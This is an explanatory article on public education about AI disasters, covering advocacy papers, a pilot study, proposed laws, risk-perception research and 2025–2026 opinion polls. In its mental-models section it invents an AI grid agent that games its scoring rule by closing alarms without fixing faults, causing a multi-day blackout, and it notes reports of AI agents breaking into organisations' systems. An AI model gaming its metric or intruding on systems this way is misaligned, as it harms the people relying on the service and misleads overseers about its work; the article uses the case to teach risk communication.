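# Public education about AI disasters, and how public perceptions of AI risk form and change

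## The calls for public education and the argument behind them

Public education about AI disasters is the attempt to inform people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) about the large-scale harm that AI systems could cause, in the hope that they will help prevent it. An AI disaster here means large-scale harm that results from an AI system's failure, a loss of human control over it, or its misuse. Human extinction is the extreme case, but an AI-assisted attack that cut off a country's electricity would also count.

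Education might change people's risk perception or their accurate understanding, which writers on the subject often conflate. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, together with the feelings attached to that judgement. Accurate understanding consists of beliefs that match the state of knowledge, held with a confidence that matches the evidence. A film about a robot uprising may leave a viewer more frightened but no better informed, while someone who learns how a chatbot produces its sentences may understand more and worry less. For AI disasters, accurate understanding has more to do with knowing which dangers people have already observed, which rest on argument alone, and that specialists disagree. It cannot consist in holding the right probability, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate how likely the worst ones are.

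The word "education" is just as loose, and covers at least three activities. One is warning people that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the matter is urgent. Another is teaching people what AI can and cannot do, which is a large part of AI literacy (the knowledge and skill that people need to use AI systems, judge their output and understand their limits). The third is training users to act safely, such as by calling a relative back before sending money to a voice that sounds like theirs. Evidence that one of these activities works is weak evidence about the others, because people can learn one lesson without the rest. Learning to distrust a cloned voice teaches nothing about whether engineers can keep control of a system more capable than themselves, and someone who is sure that AI may end humanity can still fall for the cloned voice.

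### The argument in four links

Advocates seldom set out the case for education in full. Spelled out, it is a chain:

1. Information about AI disasters changes what people believe.
2. The new beliefs are more accurate than the old ones.
3. People act on the new beliefs, as users, voters, workers or buyers.
4. Their actions make AI disasters less likely.

Accuracy is the easiest step in the argument to skip. Frightened people can vote for a good safety law without understanding it, and a campaigner may reasonably care more about the law than about whether voters understand machine learning. But the campaigner then has to know which law is good, because the public's judgement no longer helps to select it. For example, a public that expects armed humanoid robots might press for rules on robots and ignore the software that runs in data centres.

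The step from belief to action has a different weakness. Someone who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but people cannot reduce the risk that a distant laboratory loses control of an AI system by changing their household habits. They have to act through politics, or put pressure on companies as workers or customers, and one person can contribute only a little to either.

Each later section tests one or more of these links. Research on risk perception and experiments on messages mostly address whether information changes beliefs. Comparisons of experts with laypeople and studies of teaching address the accuracy of those beliefs. Opinion surveys and the aftermath of expert warnings provide evidence on whether concern turns into action. Nearly all the evidence on prevention comes from historical cases.

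### Education as a remedy for scepticism

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has called for public education in two surveys of skepticism about AI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted the skeptics' objections into six groups and briefly answered most of them. The objections range from "too far off to matter" to "we can always turn it off". He writes that education seems to be "the only solution" to what he calls AI risk denialism.

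He mainly wants to educate AI researchers. He considers a capable researcher who does not care about safety very dangerous, and he thinks the research community is not fearful enough. He also thinks it difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. For wider use, he borrows measures from the risk researcher Seth Baum. Some aim to stop misinformation from spreading by educating prominent voices, harming the reputations of those who mislead, turning media attention towards constructive debate, and establishing legal requirements. Others aim to correct people who have already absorbed it, for example by building expert consensus and making it visible, or by not associating the subject with polarising causes. Much of this is not education in the ordinary sense, since a legal requirement or a threat to someone's reputation changes what people say in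 public, whatever they believe.

Yampolskiy passes on six practices for speaking to general audiences from earlier research on AI risk communication, which he interprets as showing that most strategies work and do not backfire. Speakers should let the audience think through the effects of human-level AI with some guidance. They should name credible people who have spoken about the risk, such as Stephen Hawking, and compare AI with nuclear energy or the Industrial Revolution. They should avoid overly vivid disaster scenarios, but should not talk only in abstractions. They should use science fiction only if it engages the audience enough to outweigh the harm to the field's apparent importance and its researchers' credibility. This is advice on persuasion, and success is measured by how serious the field looks to the audience, so a talk could succeed and still leave the audience with mistaken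 beliefs.

Yampolskiy notes that sceptics also recommend public education, and concludes that all sides agree on its importance. But his own example suggests that the two sides would teach the public opposite things. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, and recommended outreach to explain the low likelihood of radical outcomes and the promise of AI. Yampolskiy proposes to "de-bias" that recommendation.

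In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and attribute the lack of urgency about AI simply to "a lack of education". They also recommend education for people who see safety organisations as money-making schemes and for people who call the risk science fiction. They suggest that education could create a taboo between countries against misuse and so prevent a destructive race. They support their central claim, about the lack of urgency, with a 2014 article by Hamblin in *The Atlantic*. A study comparing the beliefs of informed and uninformed people would have been better support.

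They also maintain that the more people learn about the subject, the more seriously they take it. But they describe another possible explanation for this pattern, which they credit to Philip Trammell. People who aren't persuaded by the introductory arguments stop reading, so those who go on to the deeper arguments are already persuaded. Concern would then be common among people who know the literature well, even if the deeper arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

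Both papers are advocacy, and they treat scepticism as error. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that each objection is a mistake. Yampolskiy defined AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He replied to the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that it misrepresents their views, and that it would be irrelevant anyway because facts are not subject to a vote. But if the number of experts who doubt a claim cannot count against it, it is hard to see why consensus should define denial.

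To his credit, he discloses that he would gain from the field's growth as a safety researcher, and he suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field evaluate the evidence. He also grants that doubt about future superintelligent systems (those far more capable than humans) should be called scepticism, a milder term, because nobody can test such systems yet. Even so, these papers treat readers as educated once they agree with the authors, so the papers assume the accuracy link without testing it.

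### The campaigner's version

Campaigners put more weight on what the public will do. Noah C. Wilson, an individual advocate, argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that technical safety research needs more time than the current pace of AI development allows, and that companies will not slow down voluntarily because competition rewards speed. Governments could make them slow down, but he thinks governments respond to public pressure, so the world needs a mass movement that makes AI safety a priority on the level of nuclear nonproliferation. He says the aim is not to spread panic. Most of this argument rests on the historical claim that public concern drives government action and not the other way around.

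Wilson believes that people doubt the risks because they do not understand them, not because they really disagree. Scholars of science communication call this the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. Wilson's impression comes from conversations with friends and family, but his account of those conversations does not entirely fit it. He reports that a common reply was that people have always feared new technology and the feared catastrophe never came. That may be a bad argument, and some people softened when Wilson answered that past escapes guarantee nothing, but a person can make it while understanding the risks quite well.

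Wilson also ran a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about a gradual loss of control. The reading took about three minutes on average. When asked how the text had affected them, 79 per cent reported more concern about catastrophic risks and about 80 per cent reported more support for federal regulation of AI. He calls it a definitive finding that such texts can shift people's concern.

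The study's design cannot support that conclusion, because Wilson had no comparison group and took no measurement before the reading. He had only participants' own reports that they had changed, and twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives. The purpose of the study was also easy to guess, so people may have given the answers they thought he wanted, which is called a demand effect.

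Wilson's effect size, a Cohen's *f* of 0.228, measures how much reported concern differed between the four texts. Wilson cites it as evidence of a moderate shift in concern, but it would be zero if all four texts had worried everyone equally, however much. It equals the square root of 1.67 × 3/96, where 1.67 is the *F* value of the test that compared the texts, and 3 and 96 are the degrees of freedom for four groups and 100 people. That test found no statistically significant difference between the texts (*p* = 0.179). The pilot is some evidence that people will say a short text has worried them, but Wilson did not ask whether they understood AI any better or check whether they did anything afterwards.

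### What legislators have proposed

Legislators have proposed a milder kind of public education. The main U.S. example is the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, a bill that Senators Todd Young, Brian Schatz, Mike Rounds and Mark Kelly introduced on May 8, 2025. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to start a national campaign within 180 days of enactment to inform people how widespread AI is in their daily lives and improve their "AI consumer literacy". The bill defines this as understanding what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and being able to use information about AI products to make responsible decisions.

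Most of the listed duties are practical. The Secretary would have to help people learn their legal rights, distinguish human-made media from deepfakes and chatbot text, and protect their personal data. The campaign would target outreach to groups especially vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, including older people. Its materials would also cover productivity tools and jobs in AI. The bill does not mention any catastrophic risk. The campaign would end after five years, and the bill authorises no additional money for it.

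The bill would also require the Secretary to measure how well the campaign works, including audience reach, engagement, adoption of best practices and satisfaction with the materials. Adoption of best practices tests whether people act. None of the four measures tests whether people's understanding improved, although better literacy is one of the campaign's two stated aims. The Secretary could add such a test but would not have to.

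In *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, the Office of Senator Mark Kelly presented greater trust in AI as a purpose of the bill, whereas Wilson counts greater concern as success. Both may get what they want by teaching different lessons, since a person who can spot a fake video may well feel safer with the technology, while someone who reads stories about loss of control feels less safe. Campaign designers therefore have considerable influence over whether people become more trusting or more concerned, but neither change by itself shows that people are better informed.

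Congress has not passed the bill. An earlier version, from June 2024, got further. The Senate Commerce Committee reported it to the full Senate that December, according to GovInfo, the federal government's publications site. It then lapsed, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The 2025 bill went to the same committee. House members introduced a bill of the same title, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2026), on January 20, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In June 2026, Congress Docket's pages on the Senate and House bills showed no later action.

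The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a legal duty to promote AI literacy, but only among people who work with AI systems, not the general public. Article 4 requires companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the possible harm that AI can cause. The duty began to apply in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, to replace it with a duty on member states and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training. The amendments of 2026 may therefore have changed the 2024 wording.

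Even if these measures worked perfectly, they would support only part of the argument about disasters. People who recognise deepfakes make fraud less profitable, and trained staff may catch a system's errors before they spread. But the measures would help prevent a developer from losing control of an advanced system only if they also changed how people vote or campaign.

### The case for keeping quiet

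Some critics argue that public warnings about AI risk do harm. According to one form of this objection, which Yampolskiy lists as "Keep it Quiet", such warnings may reduce research funding, bring on government regulation, damage the field's reputation and lead to another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. After Yampolskiy and Pistono published a paper on how someone might design a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about the effect on funding. Yampolskiy classes the objection among "biased objections" and does not answer it separately.

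Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer this objection and broader versions of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that sowing fear about hypothetical disasters can itself endanger humanity, and that adding another global risk to the list will overwhelm people and make them lose faith in the future. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that how people are warned matters more than whether they are warned, that education can empower people, and that public statements about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future) have been clinical more often than alarmist. This concedes part of Pinker's point, since it implies that a badly made warning could do damage.

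They add a response from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, who argues that if the threat is real, that alone justifies open discussion, and that ignoring it makes the disaster more likely. This doesn't adequately answer Pinker, because publicity can make a real threat worse, as it would if someone published instructions for making a dangerous virus in order to warn people about it.

Warnings may also attract attention to the technology. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention in a footnote that the alarms raised by Elon Musk and others could be speeding up AI research by increasing interest in it, which they say would be a benefit if proper safety mechanisms were in place. People who worry about acceleration do so because they think those mechanisms are missing.

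The authors' argument about the field's reputation is stronger. If researchers and companies give the public only good news, they argue, the first serious harm will look catastrophic and destroy more trust than it should. That is a plausible reason for candour, even for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. Yampolskiy left for future work the objection that talk of advanced AI risk adds to the public's misunderstanding of science and so feeds science denial in general, and it remains unanswered. This version of the objection bears most directly on whether warnings make beliefs more accurate.

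The boldest claim in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's reply to Pinker is that concerns of this kind "have historically predicted or prevented disaster". They cite a critique of Pinker by Torres but name no cases. Worded this way, the claim is very hard to refute, because a warning can be credited with predicting a disaster that happens or preventing one that doesn't. To tell a false alarm from a successful warning, one would have to establish what people did because of the warning and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

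## How people judge risks they cannot observe

People can judge the risk of driving from their own experience and accident statistics. There is no such record for the largest AI disasters, so people have to rely on what they can imagine, what they have heard and whom they trust. Researchers have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly about nuclear power and chemicals. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out two definitions of risk. The first is the probability of a bad event combined with its consequences, which is hard to apply when nobody knows either. The second is the threat that people perceive when they think about the event, which researchers can measure with a rating scale.

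### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Psychologists now call this approach the psychometric paradigm. A follow-up, *Rating the Risks*, compared League members with students, members of a service club and experts. Participants ordered the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky.

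League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while experts ranked it much lower. The experts' average risk scores correlated so closely with annual deaths that the researchers thought experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's scores correlated only moderately with annual deaths.

To find out what else mattered to laypeople, the researchers had all four groups rate each item on nine characteristics, such as how voluntarily people take on the risk, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. Many of the ratings were correlated. For instance, people tended to see voluntary risks as well known and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique that summarizes correlated ratings with a few underlying factors, and found that two factors could represent the nine characteristics. Researchers usually call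 these dread, which covers uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal risks, and unfamiliarity, which covers new, unobservable and delayed ones. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) later presented this line of research as a basis for anticipating how the public will respond to hazards.

Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, unlike X-rays, which also involve radiation. When participants imagined an unusually disastrous year, almost 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people. The Reactor Safety Study, a U.S. government assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, but an official review later concluded that the study had understated its margins of error by an unknown amount.

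If the same pattern holds for AI, people should rate a loss of control over an advanced system as very risky, since it would be new, involuntary, hard to observe and possibly catastrophic. A writing assistant is more like an X-ray, because people choose to use it and soon get used to it. Someone could therefore be alarmed by a loss of control but relaxed about writing assistants, and their answer to "how risky is AI?" would depend on which came to mind. A campaigner could also raise perceived risk by stressing the dreadful features of a disaster, without saying anything about how likely it is.

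Dread, lethality and participants' own estimates of deaths predicted the risk scores of League members and students almost perfectly, but these scores were group averages for 30 hazards. The results therefore explain why nuclear power ranks above lawnmowers much better than they explain why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which describes a questionnaire for measuring perceived threats from AI, treats perceiving a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear.

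### What comes to mind

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It often works, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

The best-known evidence on how people judge risks they cannot observe comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers told participants how many Americans died each year in motor accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also appeared to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes. Participants could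 not correct for these biases even when told to avoid them.

Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the pattern. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an analysis of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of death rates correlated strongly with this coverage, even after the analysts allowed for the true rates. Slovic and colleagues noted that the influence could run either way, since editors may print what readers already care about.

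Part of this finding has not held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American participants reliably overestimated them. Across all the data, Pachur found evidence against a difference in how people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes. His further analyses suggest that people judge these risks more from what has happened to people they know than from the news.

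The common claim that films and headlines must have inflated fears of AI is weaker if people judge risks by what has happened to their acquaintances. Hardly anyone knows a victim of an AI disaster, so people who judge this way would tend to think such disasters unlikely. Similarly, a geographer found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. But Pachur studied causes of death that have an annual record. For risks with no examples among anyone's acquaintances, people may rely on films instead.

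Slovic and colleagues concluded from availability that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, whatever the evidence. This should worry educators. The researchers' example is the debate about recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms would escape from laboratories. The public praised them at first, but the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and some attacked these scientists. This is one episode, recounted by someone who thought the reaction excessive, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

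Leaving dangers out can mislead people too. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram attributed 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version that omitted several major causes, so they should have attributed about 47 per cent to that category, but their figure was only about twice that of the first group. Experienced mechanics did little better. A leaflet that lists three ways AI could cause a disaster may therefore leave readers too confident that there are no others.

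Overconfidence was common in these experiments. Participants chose the more frequent of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. Those who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73 per cent of the time, though odds of 100 to 1 correspond to about 99 per cent. A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The lecture helped somewhat, but when these participants gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were still right only 83 per cent of the time. Teaching people to be less sure about AI disasters would be harder still, because there is no table of deaths to check their answers against.

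### Feelings about risk and benefit

The affect heuristic is a related shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something from their general feeling about it, good or bad. People tend to see useful technologies as safer and risky ones as less useful, even though a risky technology may survive precisely because it is very useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the psychometric approach to AI, describes this inverse link as a consistent pattern across technologies. The pattern is not universal, since the 1978 League study found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

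Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether feeling explains the inverse link between perceived risks and benefits in experiments published in 2000. The link grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on feeling. In a second experiment, participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing about them.

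In the same way, news of an AI system that detects cancer could make people worry less about losing control of AI, and news of an accident could make them doubt AI's medical uses, though neither inference is sound. If a public campaign covers both productivity tools and dangers, as the proposed U.S. awareness campaign would, the material on tools may therefore change how people perceive AI's risks, even though it is not about risk.

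### How a signal grows or fades

These theories concern one person's judgement, but most people will hear about an AI accident from someone else. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a framework for how communication about a risk affects the public's response to it. It aims to explain why some events that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while serious hazards such as smoking and indoor radon attract little.

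The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a report of contamination, that produces signals, or pieces of information about the risk. People and organisations that the framework calls amplification stations receive the signals and pass them on. They include the scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station picks out some signals, interprets them, attaches values to them and sends on a changed message. A message grows stronger when coverage is heavy, when experts dispute the facts in public, when the story is told dramatically, and when the words call up powerful images, such as a mushroom cloud. Experts can be the first to filter the signals. In 1984, when the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide, it concentrated on food and water, the public's main worries,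 although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure.

The public responds to an event partly according to what it seems to indicate about the future. Kasperson and colleagues call this the event's signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small reactor accident may cause a great deal because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. People may also take an official's resignation on grounds of conscience as a sign that managers are hiding something, and a dispute between scientists as a sign that the experts do not understand the hazard.

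These responses produce secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulation, protests and distrust, which can spread to other companies and technologies. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that the radiation released in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation to the whole industry. Some secondary effects reduce the original danger, but others add to it. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutting down and restarting are the riskiest phases of operation.

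Neri and Cozman have applied the framework to AI, treating experts as one of the stations. The framework also helps explain why some writers on AI place hope in a "warning shot", a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger before it arrives. An accident's effect as a warning would depend less on the number of victims than on how people interpret it. An accident that a company can present as an ordinary software fault will have low signal value even if the damage is large.

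The framework's serious weakness as a guide for educators is that it can fit almost any outcome. If an accident causes alarm, the stations amplified it, and if nobody cares, they weakened it. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict specific responses. They also rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, arguing that social responses are part of the risk. That makes sense for adding up the harm an accident caused, but it doesn't help someone judge whether the public has understood the accident correctly.

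### Why information may not close the gap

The deficit model, on which Wilson's campaign rests, implies that people who know more should agree more with experts. There is support for the weak form of the model, which claims only that knowledge makes some difference. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between them. The small size of the correlation counts against the strong form, which claims that ignorance is the main reason for disagreement. Surveys of this kind also cannot show whether knowledge improves attitudes or people who like science learn more of it.

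Advocates of education about AI disasters expect knowledge to make people more worried about a technology, but in these surveys greater knowledge went with more positive attitudes towards science. The relationship varied considerably between fields, so it may not hold for AI.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, developed the theory of cultural cognition as an alternative. He argues that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their groups, because they suffer personally for disagreeing with their friends but usually not for being wrong about a remote danger. In a 2012 study of 1,540 U.S. adults, Kahan and colleagues found that the people with the most scientific knowledge and the best numerical skills were the most divided over climate change, rather than the most worried. Greater knowledge and skill went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and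 communal values, and with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values. This too was a correlation, on an issue that had already split American politics. The same pattern would apply to AI if concern about AI disasters became a sign of belonging to one political side.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test for AI, reported in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 U.S. adults and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology. They asked about AI in general and about six uses, including medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons. They also measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and distrust of its developers.

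They then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked equations for how background and values might affect perceived benefit, and how all of these might affect support for using, managing and regulating AI. The model explained 20 per cent of the variation in the public's support for government regulation when it included values, compared with 8 per cent when it did not. Techno-sceptics tended to support AI less and individualists more. Egalitarian and risk-averse people also tended to support it more, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies.

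They also found that people who saw more benefit in AI were much more willing to see it used, but perceived benefit was much less closely related to whether they wanted it regulated. Older and more conservative people were warier of AI than others but less supportive of government regulation, so a campaign that made them more worried might not increase support for a safety law. The technology students supported AI much more strongly than the public did, but their average support for regulation was almost identical.

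The study does not show that values matter more than knowledge, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not include a test of what people knew in their model. They also assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, and they ran the survey before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. They still favour public education, as part of a dialogue in which experts also learn from the public. Their evidence suggests that facts alone are unlikely to produce agreement, but it does not show whether better-chosen facts could improve understanding.

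### Writing to the gaps that matter

Granger Morgan, Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models method for choosing those facts. A mental model is the set of beliefs a person uses to reason about how something works. Researchers first map how experts think a hazard arises, then interview laypeople about how they think it arises, and write only about the differences that affect people's decisions.

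Their work on radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, shows why the interviews are useful. Radon decays within days, so a house becomes safe once the gas stops building up, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. Someone who believes this may see no point in testing, and a leaflet of accurate statistics on lung cancer wouldn't correct that belief.

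The method can be applied to an invented AI accident. An electricity company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to respond to alarms on the grid. The company scores the agent on how few alarms stay open, and the agent learns to close alarms without fixing the faults. On a hot evening, an overloaded line fails, then other lines fail, and two million people lose power for three days.

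Grid engineers, AI researchers and emergency planners would first draw an influence diagram, with arrows from each factor to whatever it affects. Arrows would run from the scoring rule to what the agent learned, from the company's monitoring to how soon staff noticed, from manual controls to how fast staff could step in, and from backup generators to the number of people harmed.

Interviewers would then talk to perhaps 20 or 30 laypeople. They would start with an open question, such as how a computer system might cause a blackout, to avoid putting the experts' ideas into people's heads. A questionnaire for a larger sample would show how common each belief is. The answers might include the following:

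| What a layperson might believe | What the experts' diagram contains | Should the message cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes harm only if it turns against people | A badly chosen score is enough | Yes, because people may otherwise ask for the wrong safeguards |
| Staff can always switch it off | They must notice in time and be able to run the grid by hand | Yes, because people may otherwise see no need for manual controls |
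| The agent follows rules that a programmer wrote | It learned its behaviour from its score | Briefly, to explain why testing is necessary |
| The agent runs on the company's own computers | It runs in a rented data centre | No, because it would not change what anyone should do |

The resulting message could be short. It might explain that an AI system can cause a blackout without hostile intent if its operator rewards the wrong result, and that an off switch helps only if staff notice the problem and can manage without the system. It could suggest asking the energy regulator whether local companies practise running the grid by hand. The researchers would then test the message on new readers, ideally comparing them with a group who had read something else. A good test question would describe an unfamiliar case, such as a hospital program scored on short waiting lists, and ask what might go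 wrong, because readers who had only become frightened of blackouts would have little to say.

The method is harder to apply to a loss of control over a system more capable than people, because experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. An honest version would mark the disputed arrows and describe the disagreement. Removing them would make the message clearer, but it would also make readers more certain than the experts are.

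### Fear and the belief that action works

Even well-informed people may not act on a risk, and fear-appeal theory tries to explain when a frightening message leads to action. In Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If not, they ignore it. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, two judgements that together make up efficacy. Frightened people who think they can act try to deal with the danger, while those who feel helpless try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation.

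A review by Witte and Allen in 2000 supported this account, finding that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing remedy. A larger meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, which covered 127 papers, found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one when they told people what they could do. It found no conditions under which the messages backfired. Telling people what they can do therefore seems to help them act on fear, but isn't strictly necessary. Most of this research concerns health, where the remedy, such as a vaccination or a condom, protects the person who uses it.

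For AI, the theory supports modest kinds of education, such as advice on cloned voices, because people can follow the advice today and it plainly works. Someone who writes to a representative about superintelligence may never learn whether the letter mattered. A campaigner could make political action seem more effective by pointing to a bill that is close to a vote, or to thousands of other people who are writing. If there is no such bill and few people are writing, the campaigner can make action seem more effective only by misleading people.

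## What surveys find the public believes about AI disasters

Most Americans say they already worry about AI, but how common the fear of AI disasters seems depends largely on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of U.S. adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 16 per cent picked AI. The year between the two polls may explain part of the difference, but polls from the same year show similar gaps.

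### Concern in 2025 and 2026

Americans were wary of AI in general. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 U.S. adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Some 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent felt both equally. A year earlier, 50 per cent were more concerned and 10 per cent were more excited. In a poll of 1,099 adults that ended on April 2, YouGov (2026) let people choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious", at 54 per cent, while 47 per cent chose "concerned". These answers could reflect worries about anything from homework to jobs, so they are weak evidence of what people believe about AI disasters.

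Several polls in September and October 2026 asked about worse outcomes. By then AI agents had broken into the systems of several organisations, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 U.S. adults online for the news organisation Politico on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said it was "almost certain" advanced AI would destroy humanity. Another 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent moderate.

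In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, described an Associated Press-NORC poll of September 24–28 in which 80 per cent thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. That result is less informative than it looks, since few people seem likely to answer that human control does not matter.

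In the poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), published on October 21, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Many more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminate many jobs (65 per cent), or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62 per cent).

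People also seem to fear humans using AI to do harm more than they fear AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked 1,202 people on September 24–27 which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 U.S. adults on September 16–18, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do harm (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Many people must therefore fear both, which Quinnipiac's either-or question could not show.

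This preference matters for public education because the two dangers need different remedies. Someone who fears misuse may want limits on who can use powerful models. Such limits would do little to stop a developer from losing control of its own system, the danger that Wilson's texts mainly described.

### How wording changes the number

The most widely reported figure from the Politico poll, 63 per cent, combines the people who chose "almost certain" (17 per cent), "significant" (20 per cent) and "moderate" (26 per cent). The Express Tribune rounded it to "about two-thirds". The first two answers alone total 37 per cent, so 63 per cent is also the share who did not call the risk significant or worse. The same number could therefore support two nearly opposite headlines. Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but the question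 asked people to rate a risk, and plenty of people live calmly with risks they would call moderate.

The word "moderate" is also ambiguous. One person might use it for a 1 in 20 chance and another for an even chance. Someone might reasonably consider even a 1 in 1,000 chance of humanity's destruction a serious risk, and would then have to choose whether to answer based on the probability or the stakes.

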